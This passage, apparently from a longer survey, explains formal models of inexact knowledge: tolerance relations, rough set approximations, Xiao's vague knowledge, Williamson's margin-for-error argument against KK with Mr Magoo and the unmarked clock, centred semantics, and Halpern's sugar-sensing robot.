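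The other method puts two states together only when they have exactly the same neighbours, meaning that they are indistinguishable from the same states:

> w ≈ v if and only if R(w) = R(v).

Having the same neighbours, like having the same record, is an equivalence relation. On the gauge it puts every level in its own cell, so an agent with this partition would always know the exact level. To see why each level is alone in its cell, consider two levels n and m, with n below m. If n is at least 1, then n − 1 is a neighbour of n but not of m. If n is 0, its only neighbours are 0 and 1, while every other level has some neighbour above 1.

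Having the same neighbours is a special case of what Button (2015), in *Grades of Discrimination*, calls complete indiscernibility. In a language without a sign for identity, two objects are completely indiscernible when any formula true of one is true of the other, even if the formula also mentions further objects. When the language contains only a tolerance relation, this reduces to having the same neighbours. Different objects can be completely indiscernible. For example, if each level of the gauge came in two versions, one with a red pipe behind the wall and one with a blue pipe, and the colour did not affect what the caretaker could tell apart, the two versions of each level would have the same neighbours and share a cell.

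A person with Poincaré's weights seems able to obtain the extra precision of the same-neighbour partition. Someone who cannot tell 10 grams from 11 directly can compare each with a third weight of 12 grams, which feels the same as 11 but heavier than 10. This works because the three weights can lie side by side, but when the tank is at level 5, the caretaker has no level-7 world to compare with her own. She could hang a marked reference tube next to the gauge, but that would be a new measurement, and the worlds would then have to include its result. The same-neighbour partition therefore describes what a modeller could work out from a complete table of her confusions, but she lacks that table's information about her own world. The partition into components is too coarse, since it ignores her ability to tell 0 from 10. Neither partition can replace the tolerance relation as a model of what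 she knows.

### Lower and upper approximations

Rough set theory, which Zdzisław Pawlak developed in the early 1980s, describes a set by what an observer can say about its members with limited information. In Pawlak's version the observer has a partition. Doherty and colleagues replace its cells with neighbourhoods under a tolerance relation. For a set S, the lower and upper approximations are:

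> lower(S) = {w : R(w) ⊆ S}
>
> upper(S) = {w : R(w) ∩ S ≠ ∅}

The lower approximation contains the states that, as far as the observer can tell, certainly belong to S, and the upper approximation contains those that may belong to it. In the event model, the lower approximation is K(S), and the upper approximation is the set of worlds where the agent does not know that S is false. Arbib had defined the same two sets for tolerance spaces in 1967, using the topological names "interior" and "closure", and called the states in the closure but not in the interior the boundary. For the safe levels 0 to 7, the lower approximation is 0 to 6, the upper approximation is 0 to 8, and the boundary consists of 7 and 8.

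With a partition, approximating a second time changes nothing, because a lower or upper approximation is a union of cells. With the gauge, the second lower approximation is 0 to 5 and the second upper approximation is 0 to 9. The shrinking of the lower approximation is the failure of axiom 4 in another notation. A set has no boundary only if it is a union of components. On the gauge, the only such sets are the empty set and the set of all levels, so every proposition that is true at some levels and false at others has borderline cases.

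Doherty and colleagues also let the designer adjust how easily a state gets into the upper approximation. A state gets in only if the fraction of its neighbourhood that lies in S exceeds some number q. Two of the three states in level 7's neighbourhood are safe, but only one of the three in level 8's is. The upper approximation of the safe levels is therefore 0 to 8 with q = 0, as before, and 0 to 7 with q = 1/2. This may suit a robot that has to act on its data, but the fraction is a probability only if the states in the neighbourhood are equally likely.

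### Xiao's model of vague knowledge

*Vague Knowledge* (Xiao, 2025) brings tolerance relations into the economic theory of information, where the standard assumption is that information partitions the states. In this model, an agent's knowledge is the set of pairs of states that the agent can tell apart. An agent that knows nothing can tell no two states apart, and each difference it observes adds a pair. The remaining pairs form the indistinguishability relation. The agent's knowledge is precise if this relation is transitive and vague if it is not.

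Xiao then asks how an agent could express such knowledge. An expression corresponds to an information set with a lower and an upper boundary. The lower boundary is a core of states that are all indistinguishable from one another, and the upper boundary adds every state that is indistinguishable from at least one core state. The expression is precise if the two boundaries coincide, and vague if the upper one is larger. Xiao takes the idea from rough set theory, but the core is not a lower approximation. The lower approximation of the safe levels runs from 0 to 6, and the caretaker can easily tell 0 from 6, so these levels do not form a core. A core on her gauge can contain at most two neighbouring levels.

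The first of the model's two main results, Proposition 1, is that vague knowledge is informative. If an information set has a core and its upper boundary leaves out at least one state, the agent can tell some state inside the set from some state outside it. The proof takes one line, because any state the agent could not tell from a core state would lie within the upper boundary. The result is modest, but it corrects the view, which Xiao attributes to standard theory, that a signal carries no information unless it partitions the states. The caretaker at level 5 has no partition, yet she can rule out eight of the eleven levels.

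According to Proposition 2, the two boundaries coincide if the relation is transitive, and the upper boundary is strictly larger if it is not. The first half is correct, given Xiao's assumption that the expression includes everything the agent cannot tell from the core. The proof of the second half establishes only that blurred boundaries can occur, not that every information set has one, as the proposition requires. It starts with two core states and a third state indistinguishable from one of them. Without transitivity, the third state may be distinguishable from the other core state.

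A counterexample needs only four states. Suppose the agent can't tell a from b or b from c, but can tell a from c, and can tell d from all three. Indistinguishability is then not transitive, so the agent's knowledge is vague by Xiao's definition. Yet the information set {d} is sharp, because d is its core and nothing else lies within its upper boundary. A robot with an imprecise distance sensor and a reliable contact switch could be such an agent. It confuses neighbouring distances to a wall, but always knows whether it is touching the wall.

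The proposition is true for any single component that contains at least one pair of distinguishable states. The core cannot be the whole component, because all core states are indistinguishable from one another. Since chains connect all the states in the component, some state outside the core is indistinguishable from a state in it, and that state makes the upper boundary larger than the core. Every information set from a, b and c is therefore blurred, and so is every information set on the caretaker's gauge. Xiao's own three-state example, which consists only of a, b and c, is a component of this kind. An intransitive relation always has at least one such component, so it produces some blurred information sets.

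Xiao concludes that an agent can communicate vague knowledge only in vague terms, and suggests that this helps to explain why central banks and firms give guidance in words rather than numbers when they are very uncertain. But at level 5 the caretaker could say "the level is 4, 5 or 6", which is sharply bounded and lists exactly the levels she cannot rule out. Xiao's definitions do not allow {4, 5, 6} as a core, because the caretaker can tell 4 from 6. A better reason for her to avoid the sentence is that introspection fails. She knows that the sentence is true, but she does not know that she knows it, because she cannot rule out level 4, and at level 4 she could not rule out 3. To say only what she knows that she knows, she would have to widen the range to "3 to 7". Each further layer of knowing that she knows would add another level at each end, until the range covered the whole gauge.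 If she says "about half full", she does not have to decide where to stop.

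## Margins for error and knowing that one knows

Introspection failed on the caretaker's gauge because the Kripke clause makes each extra K depend on levels one step further away. A defender of introspection could therefore attribute this failure to the clause. Timothy Williamson, who introduced margins for error in *Inexact knowledge* (1992), also has an argument against KK that does not use the clause and relies only on a few principles about what someone with limited eyesight can know.

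### Mr Magoo and the tree

Mr Magoo looks out of a window at a distant tree and wonders how tall it is. In the version that Baltag and van Benthem discuss in *Some Thoughts on the Logic of Imprecise Observation*, the tree is 666 inches tall, and Magoo cannot judge its height to the nearest inch. Let H(i) be "the tree is i inches tall", where i is a whole number. The argument has five premises:

- *Observation.* Magoo can see the tree, so he knows that it is not 0 inches tall.
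- *Margin.* If the tree is i + 1 inches tall, he does not know that it is not i inches tall. Equivalently, K¬H(i) → ¬H(i + 1).
- *Known margin.* Magoo knows that Margin is true, because he knows how limited his eyesight is.
- *Closure.* If he knows p, and knows that p implies q, he knows q. This is axiom K.
- *KK.* If he knows something, he knows that he knows it.

The first round of the argument runs as follows:

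1. K¬H(0), by Observation.
2. KK¬H(0), by KK.
3. K(K¬H(0) → ¬H(1)), by Known margin.
4. K¬H(1), by Closure from lines 2 and 3.

A second round starts from K¬H(1) and ends with K¬H(2). After 666 rounds, Magoo knows that the tree is not 666 inches tall. But the tree is 666 inches tall, and nobody can know something false. Further rounds rule out every greater height, so Magoo's knowledge leaves no possible height for the tree. Baltag and van Benthem call the result a heightless tree.

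The argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which adding one grain never seems to turn a collection of grains into a heap. Dutant explains the difference in *Inexact Knowledge, Margin for Error and Positive Introspection*. The claim about single grains is plausible only because "heap" is vague, but here the step from K¬H(i) to K¬H(i + 1) follows from the other premises even if "knows" has a perfectly sharp meaning.

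### What it costs to reject each premise

Rejecting Observation leads to scepticism, because Magoo would then learn nothing by looking. Closure is a strong assumption in general, since it is part of logical omniscience, but the argument needs it only for short inferences that Magoo could carry out one at a time. Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, accepts that his formal models idealise the agent's reasoning. He considers this harmless because "bad logic cannot compensate for bad eyesight", so an agent who cannot satisfy KK with perfect reasoning would not be helped by reasoning less well.

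Without the premise Margin, Magoo could know that a 99-inch tree is not 100 inches tall, which seems too precise for his eyesight. Halpern, Dutant, and Baltag and van Benthem still reject Margin. They link the limits of Magoo's knowledge to how tall the tree looks rather than how tall it is.

Rejecting Known margin means denying that Magoo can know even roughly how limited his eyesight is. If his judgement can be wrong by an inch, we can run the argument in steps of a tenth of an inch, and he then needs to know only that his margin is at least that wide. *Mr. Magoo's mistake* (2008) argues that the key premise is ambiguous and, when properly stated, no longer supports the case against KK. One possible ambiguity appears in the second round, which starts from Magoo's knowledge that the tree is not 1 inch tall. He knows this by inference, and his eyesight limits only what he can know by looking.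 If "knows" in Known margin means "knows by looking", the premise does not cover inferred knowledge, and the argument stops after one round. Williamson therefore needs the margin to apply to inferred knowledge too. He could defend this by pointing out that inference does not make an unreliable judgement more reliable. If Magoo could reason his way to "the tree is not 665 inches tall" when it is 666, he could easily have reached the same conclusion about a tree of 665 inches.

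Williamson rejects KK. His conclusion is much stronger than the unsurprising claim that people sometimes know things without having considered whether they know them. As Dutant points out, the argument also counts against the weaker principle that whoever knows something is in a position to know that they know it, and it applies to every possible agent, however idealised. It limits even very secure knowledge. Magoo knows that the tree is not a thousandth of an inch tall, but if we put enough Ks in front of that claim, the result is false.

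### Safety and luminosity

Williamson accepts Margin because he thinks knowledge has to be safe, meaning that someone who knows something could not easily have been wrong about it. Suppose the tree is 667 inches tall and Magoo correctly judges that it is not 666. He could easily have made the same judgement about a tree of 666 inches, so he is right only by luck. Williamson (2009) defines safety by how close other worlds are to the actual one, not by how probable they are, so someone can know a truth that was objectively improbable, as long as they are not wrong about it in any close world.

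This reasoning assumes that the tree could easily have been slightly taller or shorter. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, objects that some quantities have the same value in all close cases. Suppose Magoo judges the width of a coin by eye, and the mint makes every such coin exactly the same size. His knowledge of the width is still inexact, but the coin could not easily have been a millimetre wider, so safety gives no reason for a margin.

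Where the reasoning does apply, it leads to threshold models like the caretaker's gauge. Williamson calls them fixed-margin models, and the threshold is the agent's margin for error. Bonnay and Égré (2006), in *A Non-Standard Semantics for Inexact Knowledge with Introspection*, cite Williamson's proof that "if p, then the agent knows p" holds in all such models only if p is true in all of them or false in all of them. If the caretaker knew p whenever p was true, then p being true at one level would make it true at the neighbouring levels, which are within her margin, and so on along the whole gauge. So if p is true at only some levels, there is at least one level where p is true but she does not know it.

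Williamson calls a condition luminous if anyone in that condition is in a position to know that they are. He argues that no non-trivial condition is luminous, not even a state of one's own mind. In an example from Bonnay and Égré, someone feels cold at temperatures up to 11 degrees but not at 12 or above, and cannot tell apart situations that differ by 1 degree. To know at 11 degrees that they feel cold, with a margin of 1 degree, they would also have to feel cold at 12, so they do not know it. KK is the principle that the condition of knowing something is luminous, so it is a special case of what Williamson denies.

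He also defined variable-margin models, in which the margin must exceed some minimum but can do so by any amount, however small. If the minimum is 1 inch, Magoo knows p when p is true at every height within some distance greater than 1 inch of the actual height. The logic of these models is KT, which lacks axiom B. B fails, for example, when p is the proposition that the tree is exactly 100 inches tall. Any distance greater than 1 inch includes heights slightly more than an inch from 100, and at those heights Magoo knows that p is false. So when the tree is 100 inches tall, p is true, but Magoo does not know that he has not ruled it out.

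### The unmarked clock

Williamson later used a clock to show how badly KK can fail. A woman looks across a room at an unmarked clock with one hand. Suppose the hand has sixty possible positions, numbered from 0 to 59, and her margin is 5. When the hand is at 20, the most she knows about its position is that it is between 15 and 25. She knows this only when the hand is at 20, because at 21 her range would be 16 to 26. If the eleven positions in her range are equally probable, the probability on her evidence that she knows "between 15 and 25" is 1/11, although she does know it. With ten times as many positions and the same eyesight, the probability is 1/101.

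This result depends on the range being centred on the hand's true position. *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* objects that looking at the clock amounts to measuring the hand's position. If the hand is at 23 and she can be wrong by up to 2, it might look to her to be at 24. The range she can rely on is then 22 to 26, not 21 to 25.

Dutant and Rosenkranz (2019), in *Inexact knowledge 2.0*, found a stranger consequence of the fixed-margin model. When the hand is at 20, an ordinary observer can know of several positions, such as 19 and 20, that she cannot rule them out. In the model she can know this only of 20, the true position. For all she knows, the hand is at 25, where she would rule out every position below 20, or at 15, where she would rule out every position above 20. Making her uncertain about the width of her margin does not help. If the hand might be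 at 25 with a margin of 4, she might be able to rule out 20 as well, and then there is no position that she knows she cannot rule out.

Williamson's more elaborate model avoids this problem. Each world now specifies both the real position of the hand and its apparent position, and the observer knows exactly where the hand appears to be. If it appears to be where it is, she knows its position to within 5. Otherwise, she knows only that it lies within 5 plus the size of the error, measured from the apparent position. For a hand that appears to be at 20:

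| Real position | Range she knows it to be in |
|---|---|
| 20 | 15 to 25 |
| 23 | 12 to 28 |
| 25 | 10 to 30 |

For a hand that appears to be at 20, every range includes 15 to 25, so she knows that she cannot rule out any of these eleven positions. KK still fails, because when the hand is at 20, she cannot rule out that it is at 25, where she would know only that it is between 10 and 30. So she knows that it is between 15 and 25 without knowing that she knows it. Axiom B also fails, because she cannot rule out 20 if the hand is at 30 but appears to be at 20, yet she can rule out 30 if the hand is at 20 and appears to be there.

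Dutant and Rosenkranz arrive at models with this structure without mentioning appearances. They assume only that the observer knows how her ignorance would vary with the position of the hand. In one of their examples, a shopper estimates the total price of a full cart. A few expensive items hidden at the bottom would make the shopper's upper limit less accurate without affecting the lower one, so the range can also widen on only one side.

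KK fails in Williamson's model because even a small error widens the range. If the range instead stayed at 15 to 25 whenever the real position was inside it, and widened only for larger errors, accessibility would be transitive and KK would hold. In *Williamson on Gettier Cases in Epistemic Logic and the Knowledge Norm*, Cohen and Comesaña (2013) defend models with appearances in which knowledge iterates. So adding appearances to a model does not settle whether KK holds.

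In *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*, Williamson replies to defenders of KK with a more general proof. He assumes that the model treats all positions on the clock alike and that smaller rotations are at least as hard to detect as larger ones. He also assumes that the observer can rule out at least one position of the hand, and that she cannot tell her world from one in which everything, including how the clock looks, has turned by some tiny angle. If accessibility were transitive, a series of these turns would lead from her world to one with the hand at any position, so she could not rule out any position. Accessibility is therefore not transitive, and KK fails.

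The assumption about tiny turns is the most open to dispute. Someone who knows exactly where the hand appears to be can detect any change in its appearance, however small. Williamson thinks people's introspection is not that precise, and he finds his own inner impression of a clock at least as hard to read as a real clock. In his models that include appearances, he gives the observer exact knowledge of them only as a concession to his opponents.

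### A machine with a sensor

Baltag and van Benthem restate the Magoo argument for a digital scale that is accurate to within 0.1 kilograms and a person who can read the display perfectly. The same premises imply that anyone who steps on the scale and satisfies KK has no weight. Suppose a robot uses such a scale to weigh objects. Observation holds, because a reading rules out some weights. The robot can carry out the short inferences that Closure requires, and its designer can store the scale's tolerance in its memory. Margin is less certain, because if the robot knows whatever its reading guarantees, its knowledge depends on the reading and not directly on the true weight.

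KK then depends on how accurately one part of the robot can read another. Dutant argues that, in brains and artificial systems generally, KK holds from one level to the next only if the system's estimate of its own lower-level state is perfect. An estimate can be imperfect even when the state is internal. As Williamson points out, people have to measure their own blood pressure even though it is inside them. Likewise, another component has to measure an analogue voltage inside the robot and may get it slightly wrong.

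Digital memory circuits treat one band of voltages as 0 and another as 1, with a gap between the bands, so a small disturbance does not change the stored bit. A robot can therefore compare its stored reading with another number and almost never make a mistake. Williamson denies that people have such reliable access to how things look to them. His assumption about tiny turns is plausible for a person looking at a clock, but not for a program checking a stored number.

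The robot also needs to know what its reading guarantees. The tolerance of 0.1 kilograms holds only under normal conditions, such as a certain range of temperatures. According to Williamson, Daniel Greco and Robert Stalnaker defend KK on the basis of such conditions. On their account, being in a state gives an agent knowledge of whatever must be true when the agent is in that state and conditions are normal. Williamson replies that what counts as normal can change. Shortly after women won the vote, it was normal for them to vote, but it was not yet normal for this to be normal. If something can be normal without its being normal that it is, the defence of KK fails. A designer can avoid this difficulty by fixing one list of operating conditions for all worlds, and KK then holds for the robot. But the list, like the thermometer's error limit, comes from the designer and not from the robot's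 reading. *Knowledge from Probability* (2021), which also defines knowledge by how normal different worlds are, gives a transitive definition for those who follow Stalnaker and another for those who follow Williamson.

### Evaluating knowledge from the actual world

Bonnay and Égré keep the margin, Closure and both introspection axioms. They object to Williamson's assumption that what people know about their own knowledge is subject to the same margin as what they know by looking. Dokic and Égré (2009), in *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge*, object that his argument conflates distinct forms of knowledge. As Dutant describes this approach, perceptual knowledge obeys the margin but not KK, while reflective knowledge obeys KK but not the margin. Bonnay and Égré's solution, which they call centred semantics, changes the clause for K but not the accessibility relation.

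Their clause evaluates a sentence at a pair of worlds (w, v). The world w is the centre, where the agent actually is, and v is the world under consideration. For basic sentences only v matters, so p is true at (w, v) if and only if p is true at v. "Not" and "and" work as usual. The clause for K looks only at worlds accessible from the centre:

> Kp is true at (w, v) if and only if p is true at (w, u) for every world u such that wRu.

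A sentence is true at w when it is true at (w, w). This gives the same result as the Kripke clause for a single K, but it can give a different result when one K appears inside another.

Suppose the caretaker is at level 6 of her gauge and p is again "the level is safe" (0 to 7). Under the Kripke clause, Kp fails at level 7 because level 8 is unsafe, so KKp fails at level 6. Under the new clause, KKp is true at (6, 6) if Kp is true at (6, 5), (6, 6) and (6, 7). The centre is 6 in all three pairs, so Kp depends on levels 5 to 7 in each. Those levels are all safe, so she knows that she knows p. At level 7, the relevant levels are 6 to 8 throughout. Because level 8 is unsafe, Kp is false at (7, 6), (7, 7) and (7, 8), so she knows that she does not know p.

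Kp has the same truth value at (w, v) for every v, so it has the same truth value at the centre as at every world accessible from the centre. Axioms 4 and 5 therefore hold for any accessibility relation. Bonnay and Égré prove that the logic is K45 for arbitrary relations and S5 for fixed-margin models. The caretaker's knowledge can thus satisfy every axiom of S5 even though the accessibility relation is not transitive.

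The drawback is that first-order and higher-order knowledge follow different rules. In the gauge example, "the caretaker knows that the level is safe" is true at exactly the same levels as "the level is at most 6". At level 6 she knows that she knows the level is safe, but she does not know that the level is at most 6, because she cannot rule out 7. She can therefore know one of two sentences that are true in the same worlds without knowing the other, so knowledge is no longer the operator on events that it was for Aumann. Bonnay and Égré defend the difference as psychologically plausible, because perception and introspection may be separate capacities, but they leave the question to psychologists.

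The premise Known margin fails in Magoo's argument. At level 5 the caretaker knows that the level is not 3, but she cannot rule out level 4. At (5, 4) she still counts as knowing that the level is not 3, because the centre is still 5. "If I know that the level is not 3, then it is not 4" is therefore false at (5, 4), so she does not know it, even though it is true at every level. Dutant objects that, on this view, Magoo cannot know even much weaker claims about his eyesight, for example that his margin is at least a tenth of an inch when it is really an inch. This is a serious objection, because people and robots can surely know that their instruments are not perfectly accurate.

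Bonnay and Égré also offer a compromise called token semantics. The evaluation starts with a fixed number of tokens and uses one each time a K moves it to another world. Once the tokens have run out, further Ks range again over the worlds that were accessible when one token was left. A single token gives centred semantics, and unlimited tokens give the Kripke clause. With two tokens, the caretaker at level 6 knows that the level is safe but does not know that she knows it. At level 5 she knows that she knows it, and all further iterations of K also hold.

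In later work, Bonnay and Égré showed how to get the results of centred semantics with the ordinary Kripke clause by using pairs of levels as the worlds. One member of each pair is the real level, and the other is the centre, a level within one step of the real one. Two pairs are accessible from each other when they have the same centre. These pairs correspond to Halpern's worlds, which combine an objective state with a subjective one, so the centre represents the caretaker's estimate. Having the same centre is an equivalence relation, so her knowledge partitions this larger set of worlds.

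## Is knowledge intransitive, or only reports of it?

Halpern explains why indistinguishability seems intransitive partly by using worlds that combine an objective state with a subjective one. People's judgements about weights and cups of coffee are intransitive, yet game theorists and computer scientists treat indistinguishability as an equivalence relation. Halpern thinks both are right. In his view, perceptions on particular occasions obey an equivalence relation, and intransitivity enters only when the agent reports whether two things are the same. If so, the weights and coffee examples are not evidence against the partition model of knowledge.

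### A robot that tastes coffee

Halpern imagines a robot whose sweetness sensor goes up by one for every ten grains of sugar, so it reads 0 for a cup with 0 to 9 grains and 1 for a cup with 10 to 19. With a perfect sensor, having the same reading is a transitive relation between cups. But the robot could then always tell 9 grains from 10, whereas tasters cannot.

Halpern therefore drops the assumption that the amount of sugar determines the reading. The sensor may be unreliable, several sweet cups may have dulled it, or the robot's vision system may misread the sensor's display. He represents all of these as an error of up to 4 grains. A cup with n grains can then produce any reading from ⌊(n − 4)/10⌋ to ⌊(n + 4)/10⌋, where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down to a whole number.

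The robot also has to answer questions about cups, but its sensor provides only readings. The same amount of sugar can produce two neighbouring readings, so the robot reports two cups as equally sweet whenever their readings differ by at most 1.

Suppose the robot tastes cups with 5, 15 and 25 grains. An error of 4 grains is too small to change any of the readings, which are 0, 1 and 2. The robot reports that the 5-grain and 15-grain cups are equally sweet, and so are the 15-grain and 25-grain cups, but the 5-grain and 25-grain cups are not. Its reports are intransitive, although "has the same reading" is still an equivalence relation between tastings.

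How far apart do two cups have to be before the robot is certain to report a difference? Halpern's rule gives these results:

| Difference in grains | Robot's report |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Always "same" |
| 3 to 27 | Depends on the cups and the errors |
| 28 or more | Always "different" |

The 2018 text of Halpern's paper gives the last figure as 18, but a difference of 18 grains guarantees only that the readings differ, and the robot reports two cups as different only if their readings differ by at least 2. Cups with 6 and 24 grains, for example, can read 1 and 2, so the robot reports them as the same. If the cup with 6 grains reads 1, the other must read at least 3 for the robot to report a difference. This is certain only with 34 grains or more, because 33 grains can still read 2. The correction does not affect Halpern's argument.

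The robot has a good reason to ignore a difference of 1. If it reported "same" only when two readings were equal, its reports about any one set of readings would be transitive. But it might then taste the same coffee twice and report two different amounts of sugar.

### What the agent would know in any case

In Halpern's model, two worlds are indistinguishable to an agent when the agent's subjective state is the same in both. This state includes the reading and anything else that determines the agent's reports, such as how much sugar a cup must contain before the robot calls it sweet. If we leave aside worlds that the agent finds implausible from the start, the agent reports whatever is true in every world with its present subjective state, and both introspection axioms hold for reports.

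Halpern also defines an operator "definitely", which holds the objective state fixed and lets the subjective state vary. The robot definitely reports that a cup is sweet if it would report this for every reading the cup could produce. Combining the two operators reproduces the tolerance models.

Suppose the gauge always looks to the caretaker as if it is at one of two neighbouring levels, such as "6 or 7", and the true level is always one of the two. Level 6 can then look like "5 or 6" or like "6 or 7". Two levels can therefore look the same exactly when they differ by at most one step, which was her original tolerance relation. Let p again be "the level is safe", true from 0 to 7. At level 6, both impressions rule out level 8, so she reports p in either case. At level 7, she reports p if the gauge looks like "6 or 7" but not if it looks like "7 or 8".

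So she definitely reports p at levels 0 to 6, the same levels at which Kp was true in the tolerance model. She definitely reports that she would definitely report p at levels 0 to 5, where KKp was true. Introspection fails for "definitely reports", as it did for K, but holds for "reports" alone. Halpern proves more generally that if an agent's estimate is always within α/2 of the true value, the agent definitely reports exactly those sentences about the objective state that stay true within a distance α, which is Williamson's condition for a sentence to be clearly true. Égré and Bonnay (2010), in *Vagueness, uncertainty and degrees of clarity*, compare Williamson's models, Halpern's and their own centred semantics as accounts of "clearly", and propose degrees of clarity based on signal detection theory.

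On this interpretation, the tolerance relation describes what the caretaker would know at a given level no matter how the gauge looked to her. After any particular look she knows more than this, because her impression leaves only two levels possible, while her information set in the tolerance model usually contains three. An engineer who must guarantee that she will notice an unsafe level still needs the tolerance relation, since nobody can choose which impression she will have.

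Halpern uses the robot to reject the premise Margin in the argument about Mr Magoo. A reading of 2 is possible only if there are between 16 and 33 grains. If the cup has 16 grains and the reading is 2, the robot can rule out 15, even though 15 is only one grain off and the robot often cannot tell 15 from 16.

### Closeness and accessibility

Baltag and van Benthem also reject Margin, but they keep an intransitive tolerance relation, closeness, in their models alongside accessibility. Two worlds are close when the agent could not tell the relevant values apart by comparing them directly. Accessibility depends on everything the agent has observed, so the agent may be able to rule out a close world.

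They distinguish a weak and a strong margin principle. Under the weak one, which they accept, an agent with margin ε cannot directly tell apart values that differ by at most ε. Under the strong one, the agent cannot rule out any value within ε of the true value. Suppose Magoo's margin is 25 inches and a 666-inch tree looks 665 inches tall to him. He can rule out every height outside 640 to 690 inches, including 691, which is only 25 inches from the true height. This is consistent with the weak principle but not the strong one.

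For the strong principle to be true here, Magoo's range would have to include every height from 641 to 691. His range is only 50 inches wide, so it would have to be exactly 641 to 691, with the true height in the middle. Baltag and van Benthem call the assumption that the true value always lies at or near the centre of the measured range the Centering Fallacy. If the assumption were true and Magoo knew it, he could find the exact height by taking the midpoint of his range. If the range were slightly wider, extending 25 + δ inches on each side of the apparent height, the strong principle would still let him locate the tree's height to within δ.

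Their logic has an operator C for "it is true in all close worlds" as well as the usual K. With H(i) for "the tree is i inches tall", as before, they can prove a harmless principle that resembles Known margin:

> K(C¬H(i) → ¬H(i + 1))

The harmless principle is that Magoo knows that if the tree's height is directly distinguishable from i inches, C¬H(i), then it is not i + 1 inches. Known margin replaces C¬H(i) with K¬H(i). Deriving it from the harmless principle requires assuming that whatever the agent knows is true in all close worlds, which means that every close world is accessible. Baltag and van Benthem suggest that people find Known margin plausible partly because they confuse the two principles.

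They also disagree with Halpern's conclusion that perceptual indistinguishability is really transitive. The relation is transitive if two things count as indistinguishable when they give the same result in every comparison in a fixed set. But when we ordinarily judge whether two things are the same, we compare them only with each other, so the set of comparisons differs for each pair. Poincaré's weights of 10 and 11 grams, for example, feel the same when compared only with each other, but the 10-gram weight feels lighter than a 12-gram weight and the 11-gram weight does not.

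This explanation is better than the claim that only reports are intransitive, because the limits on direct comparison would exist even if the agent never reported anything. But the agent can know more than it can learn by direct comparison.

### Looking more than once

An agent's powers of direct comparison may stay the same while its knowledge improves. Suppose a gauge can be wrong by one level in either direction and the true level is 3. Baltag and van Benthem show how three imprecise readings can identify it:

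| Reading | Levels it allows | Levels left |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |

After the second reading, another 3 or 4 would not help, because levels 3 and 4 can each produce both readings. The agent needs a reading of 2 or 5. In this example, the first and last readings alone would have been enough.

The method works only if the error varies. If errors of −1, 0 and +1 are equally likely and independent, ten readings identify the level about 97 per cent of the time. But if this gauge always reads one level too high, every reading will be 4, and the agent will never rule out 4 or 5. The agent also has to remember its earlier readings, or at least which levels they ruled out.

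Comparisons with other objects can have the same effect. Magoo cannot directly tell a photograph of a 666-inch tree from one of a 665-inch tree taken from the same distance. But if he compares both with a photograph of a 640-inch tree, the 665-inch tree matches it and the 666-inch tree does not. Baltag and van Benthem note that the most informative comparisons may be with values the agent has already ruled out. Suppose the agent knows that a value is between 2 and 6 and can detect differences greater than 2. If the value matches 7, it must be 5 or 6, and if it doesn't, it must be 2, 3 or 4. A match with 5 would leave four possibilities.

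The example of the photographs depends on Magoo always missing a difference of 25 inches and always noticing one of 26. If he sometimes notices 25 and sometimes misses 26, one comparison cannot separate the two trees. Many comparisons may make it very probable that a particular tree is taller, but Magoo will not know it in the model's sense, which requires ruling out every world where he is wrong.

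Baltag and van Benthem keep a version of the margin as a limit on single observations. Observing that a value seems to be y cannot by itself rule out any value close to y, but several observations together can, as the gauge shows.

### When the same experience gives different knowledge

Michael Cohen's *Inexact Knowledge and Dynamic Introspection* also models observation as a change in what the agent knows, but keeps Williamson's requirement that knowledge be safe. In one example, Ann looks at an unmarked clock whose minute hand points to 17, and her margin is one minute. Let e be the proposition that the hand points to 16, 17 or 18. Before she looks, she cannot rule out any position. When she has the experience that e, she keeps all the worlds in which e is true and any other worlds that are close to the actual one.

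| Actual position | Positions left after she has the experience that e |
|---|---|
| 16 | 15 to 18 |
| 17 | 16 to 18 |
| 18 | 16 to 19 |

Her experience matches the facts in all three cases, but it gives her knowledge of e only if the hand is at 17. The actual position always has a position on each side that she cannot rule out, so her knowledge is safe. After she looks, all the remaining worlds are accessible from one another, so KK holds. But a principle that Cohen calls dynamic introspection fails. Under this principle, if having the experience that e would give Ann knowledge of e, she knows in advance that it would. Before she looks, she cannot rule out 16, and at 16 the experience would not give her this knowledge.

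A drawback of this account is that Ann loses knowledge when she makes the observation. She knows in advance that if the hand is at 16, she will not know e after having the experience. Once she has had it with the hand at 17, she still cannot rule out 16, but she counts as knowing that she knows e. She must therefore have lost her knowledge that at 16 she would not know e. Cohen accepts that perfect recall, the principle that would prevent such losses, fails for inexact observations. KK holds after the observation only because the new model gives Ann the same knowledge in every remaining world, including those where the same experience would have taught her less. Someone who rejects KK can fairly object that Ann should still remember the limits of her eyesight.

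Cohen's objection to repeating Williamson's argument is stronger. Suppose that after Ann looks, an optometrist tells her that her margin for that observation was at least a tenth of a minute. Because she knows from looking that the hand is not at 15.9, she can infer that it is not at 16. She can rule out 18 in the same way, which leaves the positions from 16.1 to 17.9. She cannot repeat the inference to rule out 16.1, because the margin applies to what she knew from looking, and she knows that the hand is not at 16 partly from what the optometrist told her. The argument about Mr Magoo would therefore stop after one round.

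To avoid this, Williamson would again need the margin to cover inferred knowledge. Cohen answers with another example, in which Ann sees that the hand is not at 0 and an infallible oracle tells her that it is at either 0 or 17. She now knows its exact position, even though part of her evidence came from inexact eyesight. The example shows that inexact evidence can contribute to exact knowledge, and anyone who wants to repeat the argument has to explain why the same margin should apply after every step. It does not prove that inference alone can remove a margin, because the oracle gives Ann new information about the hand.

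### Working back from an information set

If the true value always lay at the centre of the measured range, an agent could work out the value from the range. Many tolerance models have this problem. On the caretaker's gauge, the information set is {4, 5, 6} only at level 5. If she could identify her information set, she could infer that the level is 5. But in the model, she cannot rule out 4 or 6 when the level is 5.

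An agent that knows which information set it has can infer that it is in one of the worlds that would produce that set. This is sometimes called inverting the information sets. Whatever the accessibility relation is, grouping worlds with the same information set always gives a partition. *How Restrictive Are Information Partitions?* (Hammond 1996) credits the general point to the economist John Geanakoplos. On the gauge, no two levels have the same neighbours, so each level is in its own cell. Every world also has a different information set in a model Williamson uses, which has three worlds in a row, each accessible from itself and its neighbours.

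The inference is reasonable for some agents, such as the caretaker who draws no conclusion from a dark lamp. If she notices that she has ruled nothing out, she can infer that the tank is empty, and she can get the information she needs by looking at the lamp. With the gauge, she would have to notice whether her information set was {4, 5, 6} or {3, 4, 5}, but her eyes may be in exactly the same state at levels 4 and 5.

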